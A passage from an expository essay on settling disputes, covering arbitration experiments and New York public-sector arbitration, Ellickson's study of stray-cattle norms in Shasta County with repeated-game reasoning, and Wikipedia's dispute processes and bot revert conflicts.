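| 65 and 35 chips | None, only risk | 14% | 67% |

People used arbitration more often as it became cheaper. Pairs in these experiments mostly settled on equal division, but that norm weakened in the group shown in the last row, where a player who could expect 65 chips from the arbitrator had little reason to accept 50. Voluntary settlements in that group moved towards the favoured player, and two-thirds of rounds ended in dispute.

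Dickinson questioned the final-offer version of the 1992 experiment because participants saw past pairs of offers and the arbitrator's choices instead of the list of awards. That may have made the arbitrator look more predictable, which would narrow the settlement range and could by itself explain the extra disputes. Dickinson therefore gave 48 pairs of students the same kind of list under every procedure. They still disagreed more often with arbitration than without it, and final-offer arbitration again led to no fewer disputes than conventional arbitration. It appeared to lead to somewhat more, but the difference was not statistically reliable in every analysis.

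Optimism would explain both results. In related experiments, Dickinson asked participants what number the arbitrator would consider fair. The true average was 500. Those who wanted a low number expected 466 on average and those who wanted a high one expected 524, although they had information about past awards. This difference was worth 29 cents on a $2 prize. When risk is the only drawback of a dispute, a gap that size can easily eliminate the settlement range. Optimists may also prefer final-offer arbitration, because each side thinks the arbitrator will pick its offer.

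Final-offer arbitration looks better in field data than in laboratory experiments. Bazerman and Farber's *Divergent Expectations as a Cause of Disagreement in Bargaining* starts from the fact that settlement rates are much higher where the law provides for final-offer arbitration. Those jurisdictions may have had more cooperative unions and employers to begin with, and Dickinson suggests that local modifications of the procedure account for some of its success. But professional negotiators may also be better than students at predicting an arbitrator's decision, or more afraid of losing outright. The laboratory evidence against final offers is much weaker than the laboratory evidence that having arbitration leads to more disputes than having none.

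### Thirty years of arbitration in New York

New York chose conventional arbitration, so it should be a good place to look for a chilling effect. The early results gave the critics some support. Kochan and colleagues report that an impasse became 16% more likely than under the earlier system of mediation and recommendations, and that the parties became about 15% more likely to go to the last step. But over the longer run, use of arbitration fell sharply.

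| | 1974–76 | 1995–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter negotiations that reached an impasse | 57% | 28% |
| Police negotiations that reached an impasse | 74% | 40% |
| Firefighter contracts set by an award | 26% | 7% |
| Police contracts set by an award | 31% | 9% |

The later percentages are estimates because no one had recorded how many contracts came up for negotiation. The researchers assumed that a third of the bargaining units negotiated each year, but a moderate error in that assumption would not explain so large a drop. Mediation also remained effective. It had settled about 70% of impasses in the first three years, and in the later period the parties settled 71% of firefighter impasses and 78% of police impasses without an award.

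Awards may have become less common because arbitration got slower, rather than because people got better at bargaining. In 1976 an award came an average of 300 days after the old contract expired. By 2001–2006 the average was 790 days for police and 751 for firefighters. An arbitration panel can't set terms for more than two years unless the parties consent, so most awards covered a period that was already over. If the delay made arbitration less attractive, it would have widened the settlement range.

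But the officers lose little by waiting, because state law keeps the expired contract in force and panels backdate their raises. According to Kochan and colleagues, in good times the union wants a quick award while budgets are healthy, and the city would prefer to wait. In a recession, these preferences reverse.

In New York, no police or firefighter unit held a full strike in the thirty years after 1974, while teachers, who did not have compulsory arbitration, struck 33 times between 1977 and 2007. Arbitration may not be the only reason police and firefighters avoided full strikes, since strikes were illegal for both groups and a union that strikes loses its right to keep all the terms of an expired contract.

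Arbitration also didn't cause the wage increases that many city officials had feared. Police raises averaged between 3.3% and 3.6% whether the parties or an arbitrator set them. This is weak evidence about arbitration's effect, because under Nash's rule, parties who expect a certain award should settle close to it. Kochan and colleagues therefore also compared states, and found that between 1990 and 2000, police and firefighter wages grew no faster in states with compulsory arbitration than in states without it.

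In New York, a panel of three formally decides the dispute. Each side appoints one member, and the two sides jointly choose a neutral chair. After the hearing, the panel meets privately, and the chair often mediates between the other two. Sometimes they reach a tacit agreement, but the chair still writes an award and one side dissents, because agreeing openly would be politically awkward for a union leader or mayor. Some of the awards in the table are therefore negotiated deals. The panels rarely impose anything new, and arbitrators told the researchers that they would rather leave a major redesign of health insurance to the parties.

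### Whether arbitration becomes a habit

Using arbitration once may make the parties more likely to use it again, which researchers call the narcotic effect. Buffalo and its police and firefighters needed an arbitrator's award for almost every contract from 1995 to 2007. This could be an example of the effect, but heavy users of arbitration in New York tended to be cities in financial trouble, so Buffalo may have kept going back because it was still in financial trouble.

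This is a general problem for studies of the habit. Suppose half of all cities have a 60% chance of going to arbitration in every negotiation and the other half have a 10% chance, regardless of what happened before. Then 53% of the cities that went to arbitration last time will go again, compared with 25% of those that settled. A researcher who overlooked the lasting difference between the cities would wrongly infer a strong habit.

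Studies that try to separate the two have reached different conclusions. Campolieti and Riddell, in *Interest Arbitration and the Narcotic Effect*, followed police, firefighters and hospitals in Ontario from 1981 to 2012 and found that using arbitration was habit-forming in all three sectors. Champlin, Bognanno and Schumann (1997), in *Is arbitration habit forming?*, found that going to arbitration made the parties less likely to go again among Minnesota's public employees between 1973 and 1980. The Ontario study covers much longer bargaining histories, so it is the better test of a habit that builds up slowly, but it is limited to a single province.

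The evidence on teachers in British Columbia is also mixed. Neelin, in *An Empirical Study of Dispute Resolution Under an Arbitration System*, found that the use of arbitration depended strongly on past use over 35 years of contracts. Currie and Farber, in *Is Arbitration Addictive?*, found only weak evidence of this dependence among the province's teachers and none in a laboratory experiment. They concluded that using arbitration doesn't by itself create a habit.

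Bolton and Katok objected that the standard test for a habit at the time assumed that, without arbitration, the chance of a dispute would stay the same from one negotiation to the next. People who bargain with each other repeatedly tend to have fewer disputes over time even without an arbitrator, so arbitration can do harm even while the dispute rate falls, if the rate would have fallen faster without it. In their experiment, pairs who never had an arbitrator reduced their dispute rate from 18% in the first six rounds to 7% in the next six. Pairs who always had one went from 37% to 22%, a smaller proportional drop. The difference arose because each past dispute narrowed the gap between the two sides' opening offers by about nine chips without an arbitrator, but by only about two with one. New York's falling numbers are therefore compatible with a narcotic effect, because no one knows how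 quickly its cities and unions would have learned to agree without arbitration.

Bargainers often learn a norm for dividing the money. In the laboratory, it was usually an equal split. In 1971, teachers and school boards in British Columbia adopted a more elaborate norm, a formula that tied raises to pay increases in the private sector. About 3% of that year's negotiations ended in dispute. The boards then decided the formula had been too generous and refused to reuse it, and in 1972 the dispute rate was over 60%. Arbitration probably made the formula easier to abandon, since the boards could reject it and still have an arbitrator settle the teachers' pay.

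## Ranchers in Shasta County and their stray cattle

In the foothills of Shasta County, in northern California, people could sue when a neighbour's cattle ate their hay, but in most years nobody did. *Of Coase and Cattle* (Ellickson, 1986) explains how they settled these disputes instead. Robert Ellickson, a law professor, did most of the fieldwork in the summer of 1982 and expanded the study into a book, *Order without Law*, in 1991.

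### Cattle, crops and the Coase theorem

Ellickson went to Shasta County to test a famous example from *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960). In the example, a rancher's steers stray onto a neighbouring farm and destroy crops worth $1 a ton, and each extra steer does more damage than the one before.

| Steers in the herd | Crops destroyed per year | Damage added by the last steer |
|---|---|---|
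| 1 | $1 | $1 |
| 2 | $3 | $2 |
| 3 | $6 | $3 |
| 4 | $10 | $4 |

Suppose the first two steers are well worth keeping, and a third would earn the rancher $2 a year but cost the farmer $3 in damage. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, the rancher keeps only two. If it doesn't, the farmer can offer between $2 and $3 to be rid of the third steer, and the rancher again keeps two. Now suppose the third steer would earn $4. A liable rancher pays the $3 and still keeps it. The farmer won't offer more than $3, so a rancher who isn't liable keeps it too, and the herd is the same size under either law.

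The same goes for fences. A fence that costs $9 a year is worth building if a herd of four would otherwise do $10 of damage, and the law only determines who pays for it.

Economists call this result the Coase theorem. If the law defines rights clearly and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach the arrangement that produces the most value, whoever holds the rights. The law sets the disagreement point, so it affects who pays whom but not what the two sides end up doing. Coase knew that real bargaining has costs. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that private information can also prevent deals that would benefit both sides.

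### The law on paper and in people's heads

Shasta County suited Ellickson because its law on stray cattle varied by place and changed over time. In open range, which covered most of the countryside, ranchers generally didn't have to pay when their cattle wandered onto unfenced land. In closed range, they had to pay for the damage even if they had been careful. The county's elected Board of Supervisors could close the range in any area. In 1973 it closed 56 square miles around the hamlet of Round Mountain, and in 1982 it rejected a petition to close 96 square miles around nearby Oak Run.

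Ellickson conducted 73 interviews. Twenty-eight were with landowners, most of them in or near the closed area. The landowners were 11 ranchers, 4 farmers and 13 owners of "ranchettes", small rural plots that brought in little farm income. The other interviews were mainly with judges, lawyers, insurance adjusters and county officials. Ellickson used court records and aerial photographs to check what people said.

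As Coase predicted, closing the range had no apparent effect on how people fenced or used their land. But residents mostly ignored the law instead of bargaining around it as his theorem supposes, because learning and enforcing the rules was more trouble than losing a little grass. Many ranchers also had other reasons to build fences. Fences protected their cattle from thieves, predators and poisonous plants, and fenced pasture rented for about $10 a month for a cow and calf, compared with $3 for unfenced pasture. The law might therefore have had little effect on fencing even without a norm.

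Ellickson asked 25 landowners which kind of range they lived in, and 21 knew, though a recent political fight had made the subject unusually familiar. Few knew what the difference meant, and most wrongly believed that ranchers had all the rights in open range and their neighbours had them in closed range. Even in open range, a victim could claim damages if cattle broke through a fence that met the legal standard or if their owner deliberately drove them onto the land. Professionals understood the rules no better. One of the four insurance adjusters thought the whole county was closed range, and the lawyers and judges tended to apply the wrong test by asking whether the owner had been careless.

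Ranchers fought closures mainly because they thought closed range would make them liable when cars hit their cattle. Ellickson considered this fear exaggerated. *Your Book Review*, an essay on his 1991 book, puts the cost of extra insurance at around $10 a year.

### Who owes whom

Most residents followed the norm that owners are responsible for their animals in both open and closed range. One rancher compared free grazing on a neighbour's land to sitting down uninvited to a dinner that the neighbour's wife had cooked. Someone who found a stray would phone its owner, and an owner who was a good neighbour would fetch it quickly, apologise and thank the caller.

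In return, neighbours expected the victim to put up with minor damage. A rancher who found someone else's cow in their herd might feed it for months, at a cost of perhaps $10 to $100, and not ask for payment. This is fair in the long run if everyone's animals stray about equally often.

When one neighbour's animals strayed more than the other's, people kept a rough mental account of who owed whom. The account covered everything the neighbours did together, including water supply, fence repairs and the volunteer fire department, so a rancher could make up for trampled grass by helping with something else. Neighbours avoided much of the effort of bargaining because they didn't have to agree on a price for the grass.

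Residents considered cash payments unneighbourly. One man lost six or seven tons of hay, worth $300 to $500, to the cattle of a large-scale rancher whom Ellickson calls Frank Ellis. Ellis offered him hay from his own barn, but the man refused, partly because he blamed himself for leaving the hay unfenced and partly because he preferred to have Ellis in his debt.

If one side's debt kept growing, the other could retaliate, usually starting with gossip. One resident spread word of a rancher's rudeness and got an apology. Two landowners had gone further and driven strays to places inconvenient for their owner, and six had threatened to kill animals that kept coming back. Ellickson learned of two people who had shot cattle, which is a crime. People generally felt that a reprisal should be just enough to get even. But ranchers with free-roaming cattle admitted that they worried about violence,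 so some of the good behaviour came from fear.

Ranchette owners sometimes complained to county officials about stray cattle. Demands for money were rare, and lawyers were a last resort. Together, the two insurance companies most likely to cover the damage received fewer than ten such claims in a typical year.

### When cooperation pays

Game theory gives a condition under which this kind of restraint can last. Suppose two neighbours decide each season whether to maintain their part of a shared fence. If both do, each gains 3. If both neglect it, each gains 1. If only one neglects it, that neighbour gains 5 and the other gains nothing. In any single season, each neighbour gains more by neglecting the fence, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma. It differs from the dispute over the machine hour, in which an agent did better to yield if the other insisted.

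The neighbours can still cooperate if each would respond to neglect by never maintaining the fence again. A neighbour who neglects the fence while the other maintains it gets the temptation payoff, T (5). Each gets the reward, R (3), when both maintain it and P (1) when both neglect it. A neighbour who neglects the fence therefore gains T − R once and then loses R − P in every later season.

Let w be the weight that a neighbour gives to next season's payoff relative to this season's. The season after that has a weight of w², and so on, so all future seasons together have a weight of w / (1 − w). Cooperation can last if the gain is no larger than the future losses:

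T − R ≤ (R − P) × w / (1 − w)

This rearranges to

w ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With these payoffs, the threshold is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or 0.5. At that weight, the neighbour gains 2 now from neglect and loses 2 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 2 later, for a net gain of zero.

The weight, w, depends on how patient the ranchers are and how likely they are to remain neighbours. Suppose a payoff next season is worth 95% as much as one today, provided they are still neighbours. If there is a 90% chance of that, w is about 0.86 and cooperation can last, but if the chance is 50%, w is below 0.48 and cooperation fails.

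Gossip makes cooperation easier to sustain. If someone who cheats one neighbour loses the cooperation of three, the loss is 6 a season instead of 2, and the threshold falls to 0.25.

Ending cooperation for good is a harsh response, though, and fences in Shasta County often broke through nobody's fault. Jumping deer snapped the wire, and heavy rain and fallen trees also damaged fences. If every breach started a permanent feud, few neighbours would stay on good terms for long. A milder reprisal makes allowance for accidents but deters less. If the neighbours stop cooperating for only two seasons after a breach, the threshold rises to about 0.62.

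The condition applies to any peers who meet repeatedly, including AI agents that share a machine. Cooperation can last when the condition holds, but it may never begin. If two neighbours each expect the other to neglect the fence, both will keep neglecting it, however much they care about the future.

### Where the norm gave out

With a passing driver, w is close to zero. In *Beastly Neighbors*, a review of Ellickson's book, the anthropologist Yngvesson notes that two ranching brothers filed many small claims against drivers who had killed their cattle. Ellickson described one of the brothers as a deviant, but thought the suits more acceptable because the drivers were strangers.

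Ellis moved to the county in about 1973, and by 1981 his men were running two to three thousand cattle, often across other people's land. Gossip had no effect on him. The president of the county Cattlemen's Association said informal pressure wouldn't work because Ellis hadn't been there all that long, but eight years was long enough for many seasons of dealings with his neighbours. Ellis may simply have needed little from them, since he had his own hired hands and the largest ranching business in the area. If he could gain 2.5 a season without his neighbours' cooperation, instead of 1, his threshold for cooperating would rise from 0.5 to 0.8.

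In the area Ellickson studied, only two victims of straying cattle turned to lawyers. Each had first asked the owner to put things right and been refused, and other residents saw all four people involved as outsiders or oddities. In one dispute, a ranchette owner named Doug Heinz seized three of Ellis's animals, fed them for three months and sued for $750. Ellis sued him for $11,500, accusing him of shooting two cows. They settled when Ellis agreed to pay $300 in damages and $100 towards Heinz's legal fees.

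A loss also strains the norm when it is large compared with what will follow. If the temptation payoff is 9 on one occasion and later seasons are ordinary, the threshold for that occasion is 0.75. Multiplying every payoff by ten would leave the threshold at 0.5, because future cooperation would also be worth ten times as much. Someone with an unusually large claim faces this choice between money now and a neighbour's goodwill later. Ellickson found that people with such losses were more likely to ask for money, although the man who lost his hay did not. Most losses in the study were small, so it can't show how large a loss the norm could withstand.

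Neighbours have less reason to cooperate near the end of their relationship, because they have little future cooperation left to lose. If two neighbours know which season will be their last, neither has a reason to maintain the fence that season. That removes their reason to maintain it the season before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier season, so in theory they never cooperate. People rarely reason that far ahead, but they may well stop cooperating close to the end. Falling beef prices and other losses ruined Ellis in early 1982. When he left the county that May, he had his men tear down three miles of roadside fence that they had built about six months earlier.

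### The officials behind the norm

In the spring of 1981, John Caton, the local member of the Board of Supervisors, told Ellis that he would support closing the range around Oak Run unless Ellis fenced a dangerous stretch of road. Ellis promised to do so and then stalled for months. He built the fence, at a cost of perhaps $10,000, only after Heinz had collected 42 signatures on a petition for closure. Caton then opposed the petition, and the board rejected it.

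Caton acted as a mediator, but with a credible threat, because the board had closed the range at Round Mountain after similar complaints. Caton's predecessor used to call together the ranchers in an area and advise them to put pressure on an offender or risk a closure. So residents who knew little about the law and avoided the courts still had someone they could escalate a dispute to.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found officials behind many much older norms. She studied commons, which are shared resources, such as pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems, where whatever one person takes is no longer available to the others. The ecologist Garrett Hardin had argued in 1968 that the users of a commons would keep overusing it unless outsiders imposed a solution. In a chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), Ostrom replied that some groups, though not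 all, make their own rules, monitor one another and punish rule-breakers at their own expense. Some of these arrangements have lasted for centuries. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) describes long-lived cases that include Alpine pastures at Törbel in Switzerland, village lands in Japan, and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines.

In such groups, the person who punishes a rule-breaker takes on the effort and risk, while everyone shares the benefit. Gossip involves little of either, but shooting a neighbour's cow can lead to prosecution or a feud. A group may therefore do better to pay someone to keep watch or elect someone to hear complaints.

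Ostrom compared systems that had lasted with others that had collapsed and drew up a list of design principles, which appears in a table titled *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*. One principle, graduated sanctions, is that the penalty depends on the seriousness and circumstances of the offence, and may come from other users, officials accountable to the users, or both. Another is that users and officials have quick access to cheap, local places to resolve their conflicts. In Valencia, for example, irrigators elect officials who hear water disputes every Thursday outside the cathedral.

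Graduated sanctions help with accidents. A light first penalty does little harm to an honest neighbour whose fence has broken, and heavier penalties can deter someone who keeps offending. A local forum can also decide whether anyone broke the rule at all, which gossip can't do. The people who make these decisions have some of the power of a common manager, but they answer to the users whose disputes they settle.

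Ostrom's team drew on existing case studies by historians, anthropologists and other researchers. These cases weren't a random sample, so they can't prove that sanctions or local courts made the systems last. Ostrom (2000) acknowledges in *Reformulating the Commons* that many communities also fail to prevent overuse. Laboratory experiments provide better evidence of cause and effect, though on a narrower point. Ostrom reports in *Beyond Markets and States* that anonymous people who can't communicate take too much from a shared resource, and that simply letting them talk reduces overuse.

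According to Ostrom's chapter, fishers who could exclude others from their inshore waters were also better able to regulate fishing and invest in the fishery. Exclusion makes the current users of a resource more likely to meet again next season, but it harms the people it keeps out.

### Peace for some

Ellickson argues that close-knit groups, whose members all have some power over one another and hear news about each other, tend to develop norms that maximise the members' total welfare. He does not claim that these norms do the same for people outside the group. On the road near Oak Run, for example, vehicles hit Ellis's cattle about half a dozen times, and few of the drivers could have punished him with gossip.

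Yngvesson doubts that the ranchers and ranchette owners were one close-knit group. The ranchers had known the county's officials for years and had an association to lobby for them, while most ranchette owners were recent arrivals. When Heinz submitted his petition, the board's staff automatically notified the Cattlemen's Association. Two counter-petitions drew 146 and 24 signatures, and 13 of the 19 speakers at the hearing opposed the closure. On Yngvesson's reading, calling Heinz and Ellis "odd ducks" helped the established ranchers decide who counted as a good neighbour.

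The norm against cash payments may also have favoured the ranchers, since people who own a lot of cattle have more to gain from it than people who own a vegetable garden. Many years earlier, other cattlemen had rebuked a rancher for paying a neighbour for damage, because they thought it set a bad precedent.

Some victims may have put up with damage because they had no better option. Yngvesson notes that courts tend to dismiss quarrels between neighbours as a nuisance, and that a lawsuit over a small loss can cost more than it recovers. Ellickson also thought the cost of using the law kept people out of court. The court records show that people didn't sue, but not whether they were content with how their neighbours treated them.

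The interviews have similar limits. Ellickson chose the 28 landowners for their experience with cattle, trespass or local politics. They were probably older and richer than the average resident, and had probably lived in the area longer. Most of them were also proud of being good neighbours, which may have biased their accounts. He also had no count of how many incidents ended amicably.

In *Cows in the Corn, Pigs in the Garden*, a history of animal trespass in lands that British emigrants settled, Karsten argues more broadly that Coase's and Ellickson's models are flawed, and that both explain people's behaviour as the rational pursuit of self-interest.

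Shasta County also had unusually good conditions for norms. People had few neighbours and dealt with them on many matters, and some families had been there for generations. But the county's population grew by 49% in the 1970s, which brought in many people who had no history of favours and debts with anyone there.

Ellickson does cite some evidence from other places, however. Stuart Macaulay's 1963 study found that Wisconsin manufacturers also preferred not to sue each other, and research in Sardinia found that shepherds dealt with livestock theft themselves. The 1991 book adds whalers between 1750 and 1870, who had their own rules for deciding who owned a disputed whale. Judges accepted those rules when the whalers could prove them at trial. Because the most complete evidence of the rules comes from court records, Yngvesson suggests that the whalers worked out their norms partly through lawsuits.

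## Wikipedia editors and their bots

Volunteers write Wikipedia, and almost anyone can change almost any page. Suppose one editor adds a paragraph about polluted beaches to the article on a seaside town, and another deletes it. Neither editor has authority over the other. The outcome can matter to people who have never edited Wikipedia. Zhang (2019), in *Systems for Collective Human Curation of Online Discussion*, cites research showing that two extra paragraphs in a city's article can significantly affect tourism there.

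The deletion is a revert, an edit that restores an earlier version of a page. Under a well-known Wikipedia norm, "bold, revert, discuss", anyone may change a page without asking, and anyone who objects may revert the change, but the two editors should then discuss it on the article's talk page. There they can bargain over the wording. For example, they might agree on a single sentence about the beaches, with a better source.

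If the talks fail, the article usually keeps the text it had before the dispute. This disagreement point favours the editor who deleted the paragraph, who can win by refusing to compromise. The other editor therefore has a reason to bring in more people, and can do so in several ways.

| Step | Who joins the dispute | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Third opinion | One outsider, if only two editors disagree | Give an opinion |
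| Dispute resolution noticeboard | Volunteer moderators | Mediate and suggest solutions |
| Request for comment | Any editor who wants to take part | Discuss the question, after which an uninvolved editor can announce the result |
| Administrators | Experienced editors with extra technical powers | Lock pages and block accounts |
| Arbitration Committee | A panel of volunteers whom other editors elect | Ban editors, restrict what they may edit and remove administrators' powers |

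Editors can skip steps and can open a request for comment at any stage. But those who want a volunteer to mediate must first show that they have recently discussed the matter at length on the talk page, as *I Beg to Differ* (2021) notes. This saves the mediators from disputes that the editors could have settled themselves.

The Arbitration Committee rules on how editors behave and leaves the content of articles to them. It could ban the editor who deleted the paragraph from writing about the town, but it wouldn't decide whether the article should mention the beaches. Sometimes it sends a content question back to an earlier stage of dispute resolution. According to JPxG's *Ruined temples for posterity to ponder over* (2024), in a 2022 case about deleting articles the committee banned four editors from the topic and also ordered large, formally moderated requests for comment.

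### Three reverts a day

Editors who keep reverting each other are in an edit war. Like the two agents who both insist on the machine hour, they waste their own effort, and readers get an article that keeps changing. Wikipedia's early editors considered this bad manners, and a guideline asked them to stop after three reverts in a day. But a guideline does little to restrain someone who doesn't care what others think, as the ranchers of Shasta County found with Frank Ellis.

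In late 2004, Wikipedia editors voted to let administrators enforce the three-revert rule by blocking anyone who makes more than three reverts on the same page within 24 hours. The rule is easy to apply because administrators only have to count reverts and don't have to determine whether the disputed claim is true.

However, counting reverts favours the side with more people. Suppose one editor wants the paragraph in and two want it out. Each time one of the two deletes it, the first editor reverts the deletion, and after three reverts has to stop. The other two can then delete it a fourth time, having made only two reverts each. This gives editors a reason to recruit friends or create sock puppets, which are extra accounts that pretend to be other people. Wikipedia forbids both, and administrators can block people for edit warring even when they stay just under the limit.

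The committee can set stricter limits for particular people. In a 2023 case about articles on Armenia and Azerbaijan, after many complaints to administrators had failed to end the conflict, it put one-revert restrictions on four editors and banned them from the topic. JPxG reports that the committee had received evidence that supporters of both countries were recruiting on Reddit and Facebook, although the recruits seemed to have little effect on the discussions. The move to stricter limits resembles the graduated sanctions that Ostrom found in long-lived commons.

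### Requests for comment that nobody closed

An editor starts a request for comment by posting a question, which is supposed to be neutrally worded. A bot adds it to public lists and invites some of the editors who have volunteered to comment. The discussion runs for 30 days by default. An uninvolved editor, known as a closer, can then write a statement of what the participants agreed on. Closers are supposed to weigh the arguments rather than count votes.

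*rfc.sql* (Im, 2018) is a dataset of 7,316 requests for comment, published for a study of how these discussions end. Zhang, a co-author of the study, reports that the researchers determined the outcome of 7,087 of them, dating from 2011 to 2017. Editors formally closed 58%. Another 9% ended informally, for instance because the participants clearly agreed or the person who asked the question withdrew it. The remaining 33% went stale, which means the discussions stopped with no recorded resolution and a bot eventually removed the request-for-comment label.

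Some of the stale discussions may still have resolved the dispute. In a random sample of 40 requests that nobody had formally closed, the researchers found four in which the participants had reached an obvious consensus. In two of those four, the participants had left it to the bot to remove the label. The share of disputes that stayed unresolved is therefore probably somewhat below a third.

In 18 of the 40 discussions, nobody commented on what had gone wrong. In 14 others, participants complained about the person who had started the discussion, for example because the question was vague or biased. In four more, they complained about bickering.

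The researchers also interviewed ten of the most frequent closers. Six described discussions too complicated to make sense of, and six mentioned topics closers didn't know enough about. A difficult closure can take several hours, sometimes spread over days. One closer recalled looking at certain discussions and thinking, "Whoa, no way." Closers can also make enemies. One said they later lost support when applying for a position on Wikipedia because they had closed an argument between two large factions.

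Unlike a manager, who has to get to every dispute eventually, a volunteer can leave the hard ones for somebody else. Discussions that were formally closed took 46 days on average, including 17 days after the last comment. The work also fell on a small group. Of the 759 editors who closed at least one discussion, 57% closed only one, while a single account closed 352. Zhang says in MIT News' *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved* that there are too few closers, especially for the longer and more consequential discussions.

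Wikipedia still had a backlog after the study. In late May 2024, its closure requests included discussions that had begun 45 to 68 days earlier. In one of these discussions, about the Anti-Defamation League, an editor thought the consensus was fairly clear but wanted an administrator to close it. Editors started about two requests for comment a day in 2024, compared with three before 2021, according to Wikipedia's *Requests for comment/FAQ*. That should reduce each closer's workload, unless there are also fewer closers.

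The average discussion in the study had 34 comments from 12 people, and the largest had 2,375 comments from 831 people. The researchers trained a program to predict which requests would go stale from the size of the discussion, the experience of the participants and other features. It was right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for always guessing that a request would be resolved. Discussions were more likely to reach a resolution if they had more experienced participants or fewer comments.

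This gives an advantage to persistent people who like the existing text. If they answer every comment, the discussion becomes longer and more tedious, so closers may avoid it, and the article stays as it was. The study doesn't show how often anyone does this on purpose, but one closer said that when a few participants reply to everyone who disagrees with them, the others may get tired of repeating themselves.

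The volunteers who help with disputes also get worn out. One of them told The Signpost (2012), Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, that a badly handled dispute could draw in more and more people and end in lasting grudges or burnout. *Your Day in 'Wiki-Court'* (2014) links a systemic bias in the community to unequal access to time, materials and knowledge. An editor with a full-time job and children may drop out of an argument that a retired editor can continue for weeks.

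### Who does well before the committee

At first, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales handled requests for arbitration himself. By 2003 there were too many for one person, and the Arbitration Committee took over.

The committee heard more than 100 cases in some early years but only four new ones in 2017. Lord Roem (2011), in *Arbitration Committee hearing fewer cases; longer decision times*, found that the number of cases had already been falling since January 2008, while each took longer to decide. Ira Matetsky, a long-serving arbitrator, suggested that the committee had become more selective and that its past decisions now served as a body of law. The committee has also authorised administrators to impose restrictions independently in particularly contentious subjects, so they can deal with many conflicts without a new case.

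*Conflict and Control* examines 1,483 cases that editors proposed between 2004 and 2023. It finds that the committee's likelihood of accepting a case was associated with the filer's standing in the community, measured by their role, time on Wikipedia and number of edits. Experienced editors may know better which disputes the committee takes and what evidence it wants, so the association is not necessarily due to favouritism.

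Grisel (2023), in *Canceling Disputes*, goes further and argues that the committee considers each side's position in the community as well as the merits of the case. According to Grisel, the committee tries to limit the damage to relations between editors, and well-connected people can use their position to obscure their rule-breaking. Bri, Ca and Bayer (2023), in their review *Canceling disputes as the real function of ArbCom*, note that the research relied mostly on interviews with Wikipedia insiders. Such interviews are a good way to learn how arbitrators think, but they can't show how often a less-connected editor would have received a different ruling for the same behaviour.

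A long record of contributions doesn't always protect editors from sanctions. In one 2023 case, the committee banned two editors, one of whom had made nearly three million edits over almost twenty years. In several of the other cases that JPxG describes, long-serving administrators lost their powers, often because they had returned after years of little activity and followed norms that had since changed.

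### When bots undo each other's edits

Bots make many routine changes to Wikipedia, such as correcting spelling and removing vandalism. In 2014 they made about 15% of all edits across its language editions. Each bot has its own account and a human operator, who is its principal.

In *Even Good Bots Fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016) counted how often bots reverted one another in 13 language editions of Wikipedia between 2001 and 2010. They treated an edit as a revert if it made the page identical to an earlier version. Over the decade, the average bot on the English edition reverted other bots 105 times, while the average human editor reverted other humans 3 times. The averages for bots ranged from 24 on the German edition to 185 on the Portuguese one.

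Much of this difference arose because bots make far more edits than people do. On the English edition, about 0.2% of bots' edits reverted another bot, while 7.9% of humans' edits reverted another human. But bots were more likely to revert each other mutually. Among English pairs with at least one revert between them, each had reverted the other in 46% of bot pairs, compared with 9% of human pairs. Some of these exchanges went on for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that even bots designed to collaborate could end up in "continuous disagreement". They thought this was probably because the bots' operators had no formal way to coordinate.

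Geiger and Halfaker (2018) disagreed in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*. They collected 924,945 reverts between bots, 561,936 of them in articles, from seven language editions up to the end of 2016. They then examined what the bots' edits were meant to do.

The first study's team gave journalists the example of two bots, Xqbot and DarknessBot. In 2008, an editor renamed the article "Japan-United States relations", replacing the hyphen with a dash. The old title became a redirect, a page that only sends readers on to another page. In February 2009, someone else put spaces around the dash. The original title now led to a second redirect, so Xqbot pointed it straight to the newest title. Seven months later, a third person removed the spaces, and DarknessBot pointed the original title back to the title without spaces.

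DarknessBot and Xqbot were running the same code to repair broken links, and each would have made the other's edit if it had got there first. The usual measure still counts DarknessBot's edit as a revert of Xqbot's. Any disagreement was between the people who kept changing the page's title.

Two bots are in conflict if every version of the page gives at least one of them something to change. Once DarknessBot had corrected the redirect, Xqbot had nothing to change until somebody renamed the article again. By contrast, Mathbot updated lists of mathematical topics every day and wrote the links in a long form. Every month or two, FrescoBot shortened them, and Mathbot then restored the long form. This produced 41 reverts between April 2010 and October 2012.

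The timing and pattern of reverts can help distinguish these two cases, which a count alone can't do. Half of the reverts between bots in articles undid an edit that was more than 62 days old. In 94% of cases, the reverted bot never reverted the other bot on the same page. This is compatible with the 46% of English pairs in the first study, which counted reverts in both directions even if they happened on different pages. Two bots that repair thousands of redirects will eventually undo some of each other's edits, even if they never revert each other on the same page.

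Geiger and Halfaker sorted the reverts by matching the short notes that bots leave with their edits against more than 60 patterns, and checked random samples by hand. Repairs to redirects and to links between language editions made up about 96% of the reverts in articles. They then looked for bots that had reverted each other on the same page within 180 days, excluding the types of work they had found routine. That left 3,007 reverts, or about 0.5% of those in articles. Their most cautious estimate was that no more than 4% of article reverts were conflicts.

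The notes can be wrong because they only describe what the operator meant the bot to do. In 2016, a faulty bot was deleting references that, according to its notes, it was rescuing. Both researchers were long-time Wikipedia contributors, and Halfaker worked for the foundation that runs the site. That helped them interpret the records but may have made them more sympathetic to the way Wikipedia manages its bots. Even so, they published their data and code, and their 4% estimate counts as possible conflicts all the reverts they couldn't classify.

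The two studies' findings overlap more than their conclusions suggest. Tsvetkova and colleagues also found that most of the reverts came from bots that maintained links between language editions. In 2013, Wikipedia moved those links to a central database, and a bot called Addbot removed the old ones, reverting 146,614 edits by other bots in less than three weeks. Tsvetkova and colleagues believed that this change ended the conflict they had measured. Geiger and Halfaker saw Addbot as evidence that a well-planned job that nobody seriously objected to could produce an enormous number of reverts.

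### How operators settled bot conflicts

These bots ran fixed code and would have kept undoing each other's edits indefinitely, so their operators had to notice the problem and talk to each other. A modern AI agent might notice on its own that another agent keeps undoing its work. In all the bot conflicts that Geiger and Halfaker examined, Wikipedia's editors had already found the problem and solved it.

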